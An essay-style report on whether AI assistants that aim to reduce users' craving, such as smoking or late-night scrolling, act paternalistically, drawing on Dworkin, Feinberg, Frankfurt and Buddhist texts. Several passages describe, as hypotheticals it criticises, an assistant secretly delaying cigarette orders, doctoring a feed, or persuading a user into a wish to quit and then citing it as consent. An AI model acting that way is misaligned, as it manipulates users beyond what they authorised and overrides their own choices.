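# Paternalism and desire modification by AI systems that aim to reduce craving

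## Why would reducing someone's craving count as paternalism?

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. Seat belt and prescription drug laws are familiar examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a newer version, because software that talks with people every day can influence what they want as well as what they do. Buddhism holds that craving causes suffering, so a system built to reduce suffering on Buddhist lines would aim to make people crave less, including many who had not asked for this.

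Suppose a man smokes a pack a day and most nights scrolls through short videos in bed until one or two in the morning. The AI assistant on his phone does his shopping, sorts his notifications and chats with him when he is bored. It could satisfy his wants by reordering cigarettes before he runs out and lining up videos he is likely to finish. It could leave his wants alone, doing what he asks and suggesting nothing. Or it could weaken them by reminding him that he mentioned getting out of breath on the stairs last month, or by teaching him to watch an urge rise and pass. It could also try to weaken them without telling him, by delaying the cigarette order by a day and filling his feed with duller clips.

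### Why the assistant would have to work on his wants

The argument for weakening his wants goes back to the Buddha's first discourse, the *Dhammacakkapavattana Sutta* (Pali and English edition, 2022), which sets out the four noble truths. It teaches that life involves suffering, which includes not only illness, ageing and death but also separation from what pleases and not getting what one wants. Suffering arises from craving (taṇhā, literally "thirst") and ceases when craving ceases, and a path of practice leads to that end. The Buddha names three kinds of craving. Kāmataṇhā is craving for sensual pleasures, and bhavataṇhā is craving for existence or for becoming something. Vibhavataṇhā, translated on Access to Insight as craving for non-being, includes the wish to be rid of something. The smoker's pull towards nicotine is a sensual craving. If he scrolls to blot out a bad day at work,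 that is probably closer to vibhavataṇhā. Craving is narrower than desire in general, and Buddhist texts approve of some desires, such as the wish to practise.

When a person wants something he lacks, an assistant can either help him get it or try to change what he wants. An ordinary assistant does the first, so if a man wants cigarettes, it orders them. On the Buddhist account, this leaves the cause of his suffering in place, because craving keeps seeking delight in one thing after another, and a smoker who has just put out a cigarette will soon want another. If the assistant merely cancelled the order, he would still suffer, lying awake wanting a cigarette he could not have. The Buddha counts not getting what one wants as a form of suffering. An assistant that aims to reduce craving would still have ordinary work to do, such as finding him a doctor for his cough. But to address the origin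 of suffering as the Buddha describes it, the assistant would have to affect his wanting, through conversation, training, or what it puts in front of him.

This disagreement is about what counts as success. Many people assume that someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied, and a developer who scores an assistant on how well it meets requests relies on something like that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism*, this view of well-being can't plausibly be attributed to Buddhism, given how negatively Buddhists regard desire.

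Writers on AI asked fairly early which of these aims a machine should serve. In *Artificial intelligence in Buddhist perspective*, Promta and Himma (2008) asked whether creating AI has a legitimate purpose and, if so, what it is. They acknowledged that Buddhism does not discuss AI explicitly and worked from its views of human nature, describing their paper as the first to clarify the Buddhist position. According to later summaries, they contrasted two purposes. Machines can serve sensory desire and the survival instinct, as tools generally have, or they can help people go beyond those desires and so end suffering, which for a Buddhist is the worthier aim. This contrast leaves open whether a machine may pursue the worthier aim with someone who has never adopted it.

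### What counts as interference

In *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined the term roughly as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, happiness, interests or values. His examples are mostly laws, such as those that require motorcyclists to wear helmets or forbid swimming when no lifeguard is on duty. By this definition, an assistant that weakens a smoker's craving does not seem paternalistic, because he can still smoke whenever he likes without penalty.

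Dworkin's later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, reaches further. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z (or by omitting it) when three conditions hold:

- Z interferes with the liberty or autonomy of Y.
- X does so without Y's consent.
- X does so only because X believes Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

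The words "or autonomy" mean the definition can cover changes to a person's desires. Dworkin's consent condition also covers people who neither agree nor refuse because they do not know what is happening, such as the man with the delayed order and the duller feed. The condition about motive is harder to apply. If a program has no beliefs, the motive has to be that of the people who designed it, and a company that also earns money from the man's wellness subscription is not acting only for his good. Strictly, its conduct might then fall outside the definition, though he would mind it about as much.

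The remaining condition is interference, which Dworkin calls the trickiest. He asks whether a wife who hides her sleeping pills from her suicidal husband has limited his liberty or autonomy, but leaves the question open. Much the same question arises when an AI assistant quietly fails to reorder someone's cigarettes.

The answer therefore depends largely on what autonomy is. The relevant kind here is personal autonomy, which means governing one's life by desires and reasons that one accepts as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes it from moral autonomy, Kant's term for the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy can concern any part of a person's life, including how they use their phone late at night.

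Dworkin finds two arguments in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* for protecting people's freedom to choose for themselves. The first is that adults usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. The second is that making one's own choices is part of being a person, whether or not one chooses wisely. An assistant with years of data on a smoker's sleep, spending and breathing could seriously weaken the first argument, but it would not affect the second. In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) admitted that he preferred to read Mill in the second way, as holding that a person is sovereign over his own life and has a right to make his own mistakes.

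But Mill may have assumed that people's desires are more settled than they are. Dworkin quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who complained that Mill's average individual has the fixed desires of a middle-aged man, "not liable to be artificially stimulated by external influences." The scroller's desires are not like this, because a feed has been stimulating them all evening. To respect his autonomy, we would first need a way to tell which of his desires are his own.

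### Wanting not to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order from second-order desires in a 1971 paper, which Pomona College teaching notes quote and explain. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt gives most weight to second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients better has a second-order desire but no such volition, because the doctor does not want to end up taking the drug. For Frankfurt, a person has free will when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

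Frankfurt illustrates this with drug addicts, and the smoker could resemble any of them. If he is an unwilling addict, he wishes the craving did not move him and experiences it as a force other than his own. Weakening it would bring his will closer to the one he wants. If he is a willing addict, he is glad to be a smoker, and an assistant that weakened the craving would be working against him. He might also be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, who has never cared which of his desires he acts on and so has no second-order volition to serve or thwart. The same man could easily be an unwilling addict about smoking and a wanton about scrolling.

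So the same intervention can support one man's autonomy and interfere with another's. This seems the most useful result to take from Frankfurt, but it has two limits. First, Frankfurt writes that a person may feel a lack of freedom when the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance." If the assistant removed the unwilling smoker's craving without his knowledge, he would have the will he wanted but would not have secured it himself. The other limit is that second-order desires can change too. An assistant could first talk a contented smoker into disliking his habit and then offer to help him overcome it.

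The Buddhist aim also does not depend on the person having a second-order desire. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, an essay comparing Frankfurt with Buddhism, notes that Frankfurt treats a person's identity as the coherent structure of his desires, while Buddhists deny that any stable self lies beneath the stream of feelings and beliefs. Frankfurt's reader might examine a bad desire and argue himself out of it, while Levine's Buddhist names the desire, acknowledges it and sets it aside without denouncing it. Levine overstates the contrast when he calls all desire problematic for Buddhism, given the wholesome desires already mentioned. Still, he identifies a real difference. On Frankfurt's account the willing smoker's craving gives nobody a reason to intervene, whereas on the Buddhist account it is a source of suffering whether or not he endorses it.

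### Weak and strong paternalism

Some forms of paternalism are easier to defend than others. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg distinguishes them by how voluntary the person's choice is. A fully voluntary choice is informed and made without coercion or compulsion. Misinformation, impetuousness, alcohol, neurotic compulsion and immature or defective reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. Weak paternalism overrides only choices made with impaired judgement, or holds a person back long enough to find out whether the choice is really his. In Mill's example, a bystander may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, but once the man knows the danger he may cross. Strong paternalism also overrides competent choices.

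Feinberg argues that many normal, rational people voluntarily accept the risk of lung cancer for the pleasure of smoking. He thinks the state should keep confronting them with the medical facts, and might even use taxes and persuasion to make smoking less attractive. But forbidding it would be strong paternalism, because the state would be putting its judgement of what is worthwhile above an informed man's. By analogy, his argument would allow an AI assistant to keep raising the medical facts. An assistant that secretly removes the pleasure of smoking is harder to classify. It makes smoking less attractive, which Feinberg might allow, but the smoker doesn't know about it, so he can't object to it as he could to a tax or a health campaign.

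The late-night scrolling may be a better candidate for weak paternalism than the smoking. Mill made an exception for people in a state of "absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty," which fairly describes a tired man on his eightieth video. But Feinberg adds that even a substantially nonvoluntary choice deserves protection unless there is good reason to think it dangerous. One lost hour of sleep probably does not meet that standard, though years of lost sleep might.

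Dworkin divides smokers into three groups. Some don't know the facts and need information. Others know the facts and want to stop but lack the willpower. Dworkin sees no theoretical problem in coercing this second group, because the coercion serves their own goal, though he notes that it includes only some smokers. The difficult cases are smokers who know the facts but discount them because the illness is remote and the pleasure is immediate. Anyone who interferes with them has to show that they would quit if they weighed the harm and the pleasure accurately.

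A Buddhist designer would presumably say that nearly everyone discounts the harm of craving in this way. Mill partly supports this in a passage that Dworkin quotes: "Those who most need to be made wiser and better, usually desire it least." But the alleged error concerns values as much as facts. The smoker may accept every statistic about his lungs, and every observation about how short the pleasure is, and still think smoking is worth it. Feinberg pointed out in a 1971 paper that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people judge unreasonable. Disagreeing with the Buddha about pleasure is therefore weak evidence of impaired judgement, and overriding the smoker on that ground would be strong paternalism.

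Writers use these terms differently. The law article *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* treats "soft" and "hard" as other names for "weak" and "strong", while Dworkin's encyclopedia entry uses "weak" for interference with a person's means and "strong" for interference with the person's ends. This report follows Feinberg's usage. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* adds a distinction that fits this case well, between being mistaken by a standard within one's own evaluative point of view and being mistaken by a standard wholly outside it. If the smoker is a practising Buddhist who has lapsed, the assistant can appeal to his own beliefs about craving, but if he has never been interested in Buddhism, it may be holding him to someone else's standard.

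### Goal, means and authority

Three questions about the assistant are easy to confuse: whether less craving would be good for this man, whether the means respect him, and who has authorised the change. A convincing answer to one does not answer the others.

Less craving for nicotine would almost certainly be good for a smoker, on Buddhist grounds or any others. It is less clear that he would benefit from being less attached to his job, his football club or his children, but the Buddhist diagnosis may also apply to those attachments.

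The means can be objectionable even if the goal is sound. Reminding him of the stairs gives him something to consider and reject, while the doctored feed looks like manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Buddhists have their own reasons to care about the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Buddhist ethics describes imposing Buddhist values on others by force as in many ways contrary to the spirit of the religion.

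Whether an assistant has the authority to reduce a smoker's craving depends partly on who told it to. The smoker may have asked for this himself, much as Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Dworkin thinks the crew are fairly well justified in following the original order. But the instruction could also have come from the smoker's wife, his health insurer or a default setting he never saw. Dworkin defends some paternalistic laws by arguing that rational citizens would agree to give elected representatives limited powers of this kind, with a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. The smoker did not elect the company that makes his assistant, so if he has not agreed to the change, the company needs some other source of authority for it.

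## Which desires do Buddhist texts want to end, and which do they keep?

The most obvious source of authority is the smoker himself, if he wants to be rid of his craving. That wish is also a desire, but Webster's (2005) study of Theravāda Buddhist scriptures, *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, found several kinds of desire that they do not condemn and some that they tell monks to cultivate. Webster started from roughly the common belief that Buddhism aims to end all desire, but abandoned it. If that belief were right, a Buddhist assistant acting on the smoker's wish would be relying on something it ought to be helping him give up.

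### Craving and chanda

The best-known modern account comes from the Thai scholar-monk P. A. Payutto, whose *Buddhist Economics* separates two kinds of wanting. Craving (taṇhā) is the desire for pleasant feelings. It grows out of ignorance and leads people to seek things that will please them. Payutto calls the other kind chanda, a Pali word for desire or willingness to act, and uses it to mean the desire for real well-being, which grows out of reflection and leads to effort. Someone eating from craving eats for the taste and may carry on until he feels ill, while someone eating from chanda wants to satisfy hunger and nourish the body. Payutto lists tobacco among the trades that serve only a craving for pleasure.

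*The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, a chapter of Payutto's doctrinal treatise *Buddhadhamma*, explains how craving and chanda arise. Craving follows automatically when something feels pleasant or unpleasant. Chanda arises only after the person has examined the thing and seen what is good about it. In Payutto's example, Sarah sees a dirty floor, wants it clean and sweeps it, enjoying both the work and the result. Harry sweeps because his mother has promised him sweets. He would skip the sweeping if he could get the sweets another way, and his mother may have to watch him to make sure he does it properly. Payutto adds that craving often stops people from acting at all, as when a patient refuses medicine because it is unpleasant.

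A smoker who wants healthy lungs is like Sarah, while one who stays off cigarettes to earn points in an app is like Harry. By Payutto's reasoning, the second smoker will probably look for ways to collect the points and keep smoking.

Scholars still use this contrast. Koh (2026), in *Canonical Logic of Prosperity*, cites Payutto and writes that prosperity in the early texts depends on refining desire from craving to aspiration, Koh's translation of chanda.

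### Ānanda's answer to Uṇṇābha

One early discourse, Saṃyutta Nikāya 51.15 (SN 51.15), addresses the worry about using desire to end desire. In the *Brahmana Sutta*, Access to Insight's translation of the discourse, a brahmin named Uṇṇābha asks the Buddha's disciple Ānanda what the holy life is for. Ānanda replies that its aim is to abandon desire. When Uṇṇābha asks how, Ānanda describes four kinds of concentration, based respectively on desire, persistence, intent and discrimination. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path would never end, because nobody could abandon desire by means of desire.

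Ānanda asks Uṇṇābha whether he had a desire to go to the park before he set out, and whether that desire subsided when he got there. Uṇṇābha agrees that it did. (In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, a revised version by the same translator, he goes to a monastery instead.) Ānanda asks the same about his persistence, his intent and his discrimination. He then argues that whatever desire an arahant, a fully awakened person, once had for awakening subsides when he attains it, so the path does have an end. Uṇṇābha is persuaded and becomes a lay follower.

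The argument shows that a desire can drive a process and lapse when the process is complete. It does not show that all desire will lapse, since a man who has reached the park may then want something else. Smoking a cigarette also ends the desire for that cigarette, but the craving can return. The arahant's destination is different because it is a state in which craving does not return, and the walk to the park gives us no reason to believe that anyone can reach such a state.

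Philosophers had much the same argument around 1980 in the journal *Philosophy East and West*. Herman, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, held that anyone who desires to stop desiring has only replaced one desire with another, but that a person who fully sees this will let go of that goal as well. Alt (1980) replied, much as Ānanda had, that if I desire to eliminate my other desires and succeed, I have satisfied that desire too, and it ends with the others. Visvader (1980), in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"*, agreed that people can sometimes give up their desires by first adding one. But he thought that removing particular desires achieves little while the "desiring mind" that produces them remains. This is a reasonable warning against treating cravings one at a time, because a smoker who loses his taste for nicotine may start eating or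 scrolling more.

### How well the texts support the contrast

SN 51.15 is awkward for Payutto's scheme because the Pali uses one word, chanda, for both the desire that monks aim to abandon and the desire on which they base their concentration. Ancient commentators took the first chanda to mean craving, so that a wholesome desire drives out an unwholesome one. In Buddhadhamma, Payutto disagrees and says he thinks Ānanda means the same desire throughout, which ends when the monk achieves his aim. In his view, people should drop craving as soon as it arises but act on chanda until they have done what they set out to do.

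Other passages also treat chanda as both harmful and useful. In one discourse the Buddha calls chanda the root of suffering, and sensual chanda comes first in the standard list of five hindrances. Yet in the standard account of right effort, a monk generates chanda to prevent unwholesome states from arising. Payutto explains that the commentaries mention three kinds of chanda (craving, the desire to act and the desire for wholesome qualities), although no single passage lists them together. For convenience, he calls the first taṇhā and the other two chanda. This clear division between taṇhā and chanda therefore comes more from commentators and modern teachers than from the discourses.

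Webster reaches a compatible conclusion from the Abhidhamma, the part of the canon that analyses mental states, and from later manuals based on it. In this tradition, the moral quality of chanda depends on the other mental factors that accompany it, and its object alone does not determine whether it is wholesome. So two people may both want to stop smoking, but only one of them may want it in a wholesome way.

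Scholars also disagree about whether craving (taṇhā) can be wholesome. The *Nettipakaraṇa*, a Pali guide to interpretation, distinguishes skilful from unskilful taṇhā. Robert Morrison argued in *Two Cheers for Taṇhā* that there would be no Buddhist spiritual life without craving. Bruce Matthews thought that wholesome craving was at best a stepping stone towards getting rid of craving. Webster is closer to Matthews. He accepts that grasping after spiritual truth is better than grasping after an enemy's suffering, but he doesn't think this makes craving worth praising, since something can be better than a worse alternative and still be bad. Morrison's argument would be convincing if craving were the only desire Buddhists could work with, but they also have chanda.

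### Giving up craving by relying on craving

Much of this dispute stems from the discourse Aṅguttara Nikāya 4.159 (AN 4.159). In Access to Insight's version, titled *Bhikkhuni Sutta*, a nun sends word to Ānanda that she is severely ill and asks him to visit. According to Payutto, she had fallen in love with him. Ānanda finds her lying down with her head covered and teaches her that the body comes into being through food, craving, conceit and sexual intercourse.

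Ānanda tells the nun that a monk relies on food to give up food, by eating only what he needs to live and practise. He relies on craving when he hears that another monk has won liberation and hopes to do the same, and eventually he abandons craving. He relies on conceit in a similar way, except that he responds to the news by thinking, "Then why not me?" Ānanda makes an exception for sexual intercourse, which a monk must simply give up. The nun then gets up and confesses her fault.

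Tan (2005), in *The Discourse to a Nun (on Craving)*, calls the method sublimation, which means channeling unacceptable impulses in acceptable ways. According to a translator's note in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, Ānanda's words are almost the same in a Chinese parallel to the Pali text, though in the Chinese version the nun exposes herself instead of lying down.

This makes the Buddhist position more permissive than the simple contrast suggests. A man who decides to quit because his brother did, and he refuses to be outdone, has a motive very like the monk's conceit. Ānanda would apparently let him use it. Payutto also accepts the method, but says it has failed if the person never comes to value the practice for its own sake.

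### The wish to be free as consent

These texts suggest a model of consent, although neither Ānanda nor Payutto was writing about consent. A person's wish to be free of a craving can authorise someone else to help weaken it. A Buddhist designer can consistently rely on this wish, because the texts keep it until it is fulfilled. Wanting to quit doesn't imply agreement to a particular method, so an assistant would still have to ask. If the person agrees, the help is not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, which requires a lack of consent. The permission covers only that craving and ends when the person succeeds or changes their mind.

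The smoker who gives this permission closely resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who has a second-order desire not to be moved by his craving. Webster describes Buddhist effort as a higher-order desire to overcome lower-order ones. But chanda differs from second-order desire in two ways. It can be a first-order desire, as when a smoker wants to climb the stairs without stopping for breath and isn't thinking about his own desires. Payutto also reserves the word for desires that aim at something good, while Frankfurt does not restrict what a second-order desire may favour. For Frankfurt, the willing addict's approval of his habit counts as fully as the unwilling addict's regret.

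This last difference matters a great deal for consent. If a desire's authority came from its goodness, a designer could overrule a contented smoker in the name of the wholesome desire he ought to have. The model avoids this only if permission depends on the smoker actually having that desire. Frankfurt is the better guide on this point, while Payutto's account is more useful for deciding what help to offer once someone has asked for it.

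### Three smokers

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that she wants to stop smoking because she is tired of planning her day around cigarette breaks. She agrees to reminders, practice in watching an urge pass, and a one-day delay on any cigarette order. The assistant may do all of this, but it may not try to reduce her fondness for wine or her attachment to her job, even if a Buddhist would see craving there too. The reminders should stop once she no longer thinks about cigarettes. If she demands a packet at midnight, her present wish conflicts with her earlier one, and what the assistant should do may depend on whether she agreed in advance to be held to the earlier wish.

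Colin is content to smoke, knows the risks and has no wish to quit, so he has given the assistant no authority to weaken his craving. Payutto holds that everyone has an innate desire for goodness and a healthy life, but that desire doesn't amount to consent. Colin can want to be healthy in general without wanting to be free of this craving, and he may have weighed his health against smoking and chosen to smoke. Treating his supposed deeper desire as consent would be strong paternalism. Payutto also gives a Buddhist reason for restraint. He describes equanimity as the form goodwill takes when others are able to be responsible for themselves, and says that we should then not interfere. The assistant can still answer honestly if Colin asks what smoking is doing to him.

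On Monday morning Imran wants to quit, partly because his girlfriend hates the smell, but by Friday night he has changed his mind. His mixed motives do not rule out help, given what Ānanda told the nun. His changes of mind are more of a problem, because the assistant could always use a remark from Monday to justify what it did on Friday. Payutto cites two discourses, the *Kīṭāgiri Sutta* and the *Caṅkī Sutta*, in which a student hears a teaching, remembers it, examines what it means and comes to accept it. Chanda arises only after that, followed by effort. Imran seems to be still at the stage of examining. The assistant should probably let him think the question through, and help with small measures that he agrees to at the time and can easily reverse. Weakening his craving while he is still deciding would partly make the decision for him.

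### When the wish is itself craving, or someone else's work

The wish to be free of a craving may be another craving. Payutto counts it as craving when people want to reach a stage of awakening to surpass ordinary people. He says the same of wanting Nibbāna, the end of craving and suffering, because one imagines it as a place of pleasure or an escape from oneself. A smoker may likewise want to quit so that his running club will admire him, or because he is disgusted with himself and wants to be someone else.

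Neither motive invalidates his consent, since people often validly agree to things for poor reasons. But his motive should affect the help he gets. If he wants admiration, a public count of smoke-free days would encourage that wish, and Payutto expects people who work for praise to suffer when it doesn't come. If he is disgusted with himself, reminders of his failures could make things worse. An assistant that has only his messages and purchases to go on may also be unable to tell which motive he has. Webster suggests that the difference between wholesome and unwholesome desire may be hard to see from outside the person.

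A more serious problem is that the assistant may have produced the wish. It could spend a month making Colin uneasy about smoking and then cite his unease as permission. We cannot solve this by requiring that his wish be free of outside influence, because hardly any wish is. The monk in AN 4.159 wanted liberation because he had heard that someone else had attained it. The student in the *Caṅkī Sutta* also listens to a teacher before chanda arises in him, but he examines the teaching in between. If the assistant gave Colin accurate information, told him what it was trying to do and left him room to disagree, his new wish could count as his own. If it relied on invented statistics or a steady supply of frightening pictures, the wish is poor evidence of consent, however sincerely he now holds it. Even a wish he reached fairly would authorise only what the assistant did afterwards, so the month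 of persuasion would need another justification.

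## Can anyone free another person from craving?

Ruth has given her assistant permission to help weaken her craving, but several well-known Buddhist texts say that no one else can do the work for her. Two are verses in the *Dhammapada*, a collection of the Buddha's sayings. Verse 165, in Access to Insight's *Attavagga*, teaches that people defile themselves by doing evil and purify themselves by leaving it undone, and ends "no one can purify another." Verse 276, in Access to Insight's *Maggavagga*, begins "You yourselves must strive; the Buddhas only point the way." In *Dhotaka's Questions*, Dhotaka asks the Buddha to release him from his perplexity. The Buddha answers that he cannot release anyone, but Dhotaka will "cross over this flood" by knowing the Dhamma, the Buddha's teaching.

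### What self-reliance means

The *Mahāparinibbānasutta* (Dīgha Nikāya 16, or DN 16), which describes the end of the Buddha's life, suggests that being one's own refuge means doing a practice learned from somebody else, rather than trusting one's own opinions. After the Buddha has been ill, Ānanda admits he took comfort in thinking that the Buddha would not die without first saying something about the community of monks. The Buddha asks what more the community expects of him. He has kept nothing back in a "teacher's fist", as Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Sickness* translates it, and in Pariyatti's *Be an Island within yourselves!* he adds that he does not think of the community as depending on him. He tells Ānanda to live as his own island and refuge, with the teaching as his refuge. A monk does this by mindfully observing his body, feelings and mind.

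The discourse to the Kālāmas (AN 3.65) seems to go further. The Kālāmas of Kesaputta complain that visiting teachers praise their own doctrines and run down everyone else's. In the version on dhamma.gift, the Buddha tells them not to go by tradition, scripture, logical reasoning or respect for a guru, but to abandon something when they know for themselves that it is blameworthy and leads to harm. He then asks whether greed benefits or harms the person who feels it, and they reply that it harms him. The monk Soma Thera subtitled his translation, Access to Insight's *Kalama Sutta*, "The Buddha's Charter of Free Inquiry".

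Later scholars doubt that the Kālāma Sutta is quite a charter for free inquiry. Bodhi, in *A Look at the Kalama Sutta*, points out that the Kālāmas were not yet disciples, so the Buddha gave them advice they could test without first having faith in him. Evans (2007), in *Doubting the Kālāma-Sutta*, notes that the Kālāmas ask who is telling the truth, not how to discover it. The Buddha's tests include whether the wise approve, which is an appeal to authority, and the Kālāmas finally commit themselves to him in an act of faith.

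The text is also uncertain. Anālayo (2016), in *Selected Madhyama-āgama Discourse Passages and their Pāli Parallels*, reports that in the Chinese parallel the Buddha tells the Kālāmas not to doubt, and finds it hard to decide which version is earlier. Another discourse is better evidence for free inquiry, because its Pali and Chinese versions both encourage a prospective disciple to investigate whether the Buddha really is awakened (Anālayo, *The Scope of Free Inquiry*). So early Buddhists probably valued inquiry, but they also expected people to learn from a teacher and to trust him to some extent.

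### The accountant's question

*To Gaṇaka Moggallāna* (Majjhima Nikāya [MN] 107) gives the fullest account of what a teacher can do. Gaṇaka Moggallāna, a brahmin and accountant, remarks that archers train step by step, and that accountants start an apprentice on "one one, two twos" and work up to a hundred. He asks whether the Buddha's teaching has a training like this.

The Buddha says he trains monks step by step, and compares himself to a horse-tamer who first gets a colt used to the bit. He begins by telling a monk to keep the rules of conduct. Once the monk does so, the Buddha tells him to guard his senses, so that he does not dwell on sights and sounds that stir up greed. Next the monk is to eat in moderation, stay wakeful, and be alert in everything he does, from walking to chewing. Finally he finds a secluded place, clears his mind of covetousness, ill will and other hindrances, and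 enters four stages of deep meditation.

The accountant asks whether all the disciples who receive this instruction reach Nibbāna. The Buddha replies that some do and some don't. The accountant asks why some don't, given that Nibbāna exists, the path exists and the Buddha is there as a guide.

The Buddha asks the accountant whether he knows the road to the city of Rājagaha, and he says he does. Suppose, the Buddha says, that two men ask him the way. He tells them both to follow the road until they see a certain village, then a certain town, and then Rājagaha with its parks and lakes. One man takes a wrong road and ends up out west, while the other arrives safely. The Buddha asks why only one of them arrived. "What can I do about that, Master Gotama?" the accountant says. "I'm the one who shows the way." The Buddha says that the same is true of him.

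The Buddha never explains why the first man went wrong. The accountant's own explanation is that some people become monks for a living, without conviction, and are lazy or deceitful. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the story, since a sincere traveller can also take the wrong road.

Both travellers came to the accountant already wanting to go to Rājagaha, so the story applies to people like Ruth, who have chosen a destination and asked for directions. It does not justify seeking out Colin and persuading him that he ought to travel. In some Buddhist stories, a teacher does lure people onto the road, which raises separate problems. The horse-tamer comparison fits less well because a colt does not ask to be trained, but the Buddha applies it to monks, who have already left home to train.

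### Two ways to read "no one can purify another"

The statement that nobody can free another person from craving can be read causally or constitutively. On the causal reading, nobody in fact has the power to remove another person's craving. On the constitutive reading, liberation consists partly in understanding. If someone removed a man's craving from outside and he gained no insight, he would not be liberated, even if he felt exactly as a liberated person does. Similarly, a crane could lift a piano for me, but no machine, however powerful, could learn to play it for me.

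*Points of Controversy*, a translation of an early Theravāda work on disputes between Buddhist schools, includes a debate about whether one person can control another's mind. The debate conflates two questions. The Theravādin asks whether anyone can order another person's mind not to lust, which is a question about power. He also asks whether one person can act while another experiences the result, which is a question about whose action it is. His opponents, the Mahāsaṅghikas, reply that some people have admittedly won great powers, which surely include control over other minds. This is a fair reply to the question about power, but it doesn't address whose action it is.

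If the causal reading is right, an AI that tried to alter people's wants directly would fail. For particular cravings, though, the causal reading already looks false. Doctors prescribe varenicline, a drug that reduces the urge to smoke, and a video feed can strengthen a taste in one evening. Removing craving as a whole may be much harder, because it moves on from cigarettes to something else, but this could be a limit of present tools. If a future system could do it, the causal reading would give its designer no reason to hold back. A compassionate designer might even feel obliged to go ahead.

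The constitutive reading has better support as an account of liberation. In *To Lohicca* (DN 12), the Buddha describes a monk who sees suffering, its origin, its end and the path for what they are. The monk gains release by "thus knowing, thus seeing", and knows he has gained it. Dhotaka, too, is to cross the flood by knowing. In his first discourse, the Buddha equates the end of suffering with the end of craving, so a designer could object that it shouldn't matter how the craving ends. But in the same discourse he describes this ending as something a person has to realise for himself, on a path that includes right view.

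Suppose Ruth and Imran stop wanting cigarettes on the same day and feel equally well afterwards. Ruth spent three months watching urges rise and pass, while Imran agreed to let a device damp the urge as he slept. Ruth may cope better when she next craves something else, but that is only a difference in later effects. The stronger, constitutive claim is that even if Imran never craved anything again, he would lack an understanding that Ruth has begun to acquire. Anyone who cares only about how much people suffer will find this hard to accept, and may reasonably prefer Imran's method because it is quicker.

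This does not make Imran's device wrong. He wanted to stop smoking, not to reach Nibbāna, and relief from a craving can be good for him without being liberation. But the constitutive reading removes one justification for using such a device on someone who has not agreed to it. The designer could not claim to be liberating Colin by secretly switching off his taste for cigarettes. At best this would spare him a harmful habit, and it would still be strong paternalism.

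A more advanced device might also produce the insight, so that Imran woke up understanding craving as clearly as a monk does after years of practice. The constitutive reading would then give no obvious reason to deny that he was free, unless the understanding had to come from his own effort. Dhammapada 165 suggests that it might have to, but the verse is about people's own good and evil deeds, and the people who composed these texts had no reason to consider such a device.

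### Texts and traditions that favour outside help

Lohicca, the brahmin in DN 12, takes self-reliance to the extreme of thinking that anyone who discovers a good teaching should keep it to himself, "for what can one person do for another?" He compares teaching others to cutting through an old bond only to make a new one. His barber, Rosika, reports this view to the Buddha and asks him to talk Lohicca out of it.

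The Buddha raises the subject with Lohicca, who governs the district of Sālavatikā by royal grant. He asks him to imagine someone saying that Lohicca alone should enjoy the district's revenues. Lohicca agrees that such a person would be obstructing the district's people and would not have their welfare at heart. The Buddha argues that someone who tells teachers to keep quiet likewise obstructs the people who could attain liberation by listening to them. He also warns that wrong views lead to rebirth in hell or as an animal.

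But the Buddha does not reject the slogan altogether. He applies it to three kinds of teacher:

- One has not reached the goal himself and has pupils who will not listen. He is like a man who pursues a woman as she pulls away.
- Another has not reached the goal but has willing pupils. He is like a man who weeds someone else's field and neglects his own.
- The last has reached the goal, but his pupils will not listen. He has cut one bond and made another, just as Lohicca said.

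The notes to *With Lohicca*, another translation, call Lohicca's view "not entirely wrong", since it is sometimes best not to teach. An assistant that kept sending Colin lessons on craving would deserve this criticism even if every lesson were accurate. The second comparison raises a problem for Ruth's assistant too, because she is willing but the assistant has attained nothing. Whether this matters depends partly on whether the assistant acts as her teacher or more like a companion.

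DN 12 allows a teacher to persuade someone who has not asked for it. Rosika wanted the Buddha to correct Lohicca, but Lohicca never requested this. Afterwards Lohicca says it was as if someone had seized him by the hair as he fell into hell and set him on firm ground. Taken literally, this would be a rescue without consent. But the Buddha told him openly which view he was questioning, then gave arguments that Lohicca could have rejected. The threat of hell puts more pressure on Lohicca than the questions do, although the Buddha presents it as a fact he believes.

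Other Buddhists also credited the Buddha with more than showing the way. Elsewhere in *Points of Controversy*, the Hetuvādins argue that one person can give happiness to another. They quote the monk Udāyin, who said that the Buddha had rid his followers of many sufferings and given them many kinds of happiness. Udāyin may only have been expressing gratitude, as a pupil does when she says that her teacher gave her French. Evans cites a stronger argument from Peter Masefield, that people in the early discourses needed the Buddha's personal teaching to become enlightened. If so, outside help was necessary, though the accountant's story shows that it was not sufficient.

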